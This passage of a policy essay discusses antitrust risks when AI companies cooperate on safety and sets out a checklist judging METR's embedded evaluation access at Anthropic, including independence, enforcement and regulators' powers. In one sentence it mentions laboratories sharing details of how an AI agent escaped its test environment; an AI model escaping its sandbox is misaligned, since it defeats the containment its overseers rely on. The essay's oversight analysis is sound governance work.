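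Judges have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, while presenting their cooperation as joint research on smog. AI companies could similarly agree on a safety standard that suits all of them and keeps out a smaller rival.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share. Customers lose nothing if two laboratories exchange details of how an agent escaped its test environment, but the laboratories are restricting competition if they agree on when to release their next models. Ball suggests that a government agency or a private regulator could pass safety information between companies so that they don't have to deal with each other directly. In November, most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed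 a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step, because an exemption would be hard to keep narrow. The safest route to an agreed slowdown is a law that imposes it.

### A checklist for judging a partnership

The questions below apply to any of these designs, but the answers are about METR's access to Anthropic, which gives outsiders the deepest view of a leading developer.

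| Question | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Can the checker discover a problem that nobody has pointed out? | Mostly yes, because it has internal tools and can talk to staff, though the team is small |
| Can it afford to report bad news? | Partly. Anthropic did not pay for its November assessment, but METR depends on Anthropic for access |
| Can outsiders judge its conclusions? | Often not. It can say what Anthropic removed, but not what the evidence was |
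| Does the firm have to respond? | No, although Anthropic has changed its position after some reviews |
| Can somebody outside the firm punish it? | Not under the agreement. A state could use the findings if they revealed a breach of a law such as SB 53 |
| Do the people at risk have a say? | No |
| Does the arrangement avoid coordination between competitors? | Yes, if METR keeps each company's secrets from the others |
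| What happens if the firm ends it? | The evaluators leave, and Anthropic suffers some bad publicity |

Embedded evaluation is good at finding problems but does little to make anyone act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on companies' decisions. Legislators could fix several of its weaknesses by requiring the largest developers to admit an evaluator assigned by a public body and funded by an industry levy.

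A regulator could start with powers that already exist. The EU's AI Office can demand information about models on the EU market, and its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. It could therefore ask Anthropic for much of the evidence that the company refused to give the House of Commons, and fine the company if its answer was incomplete.
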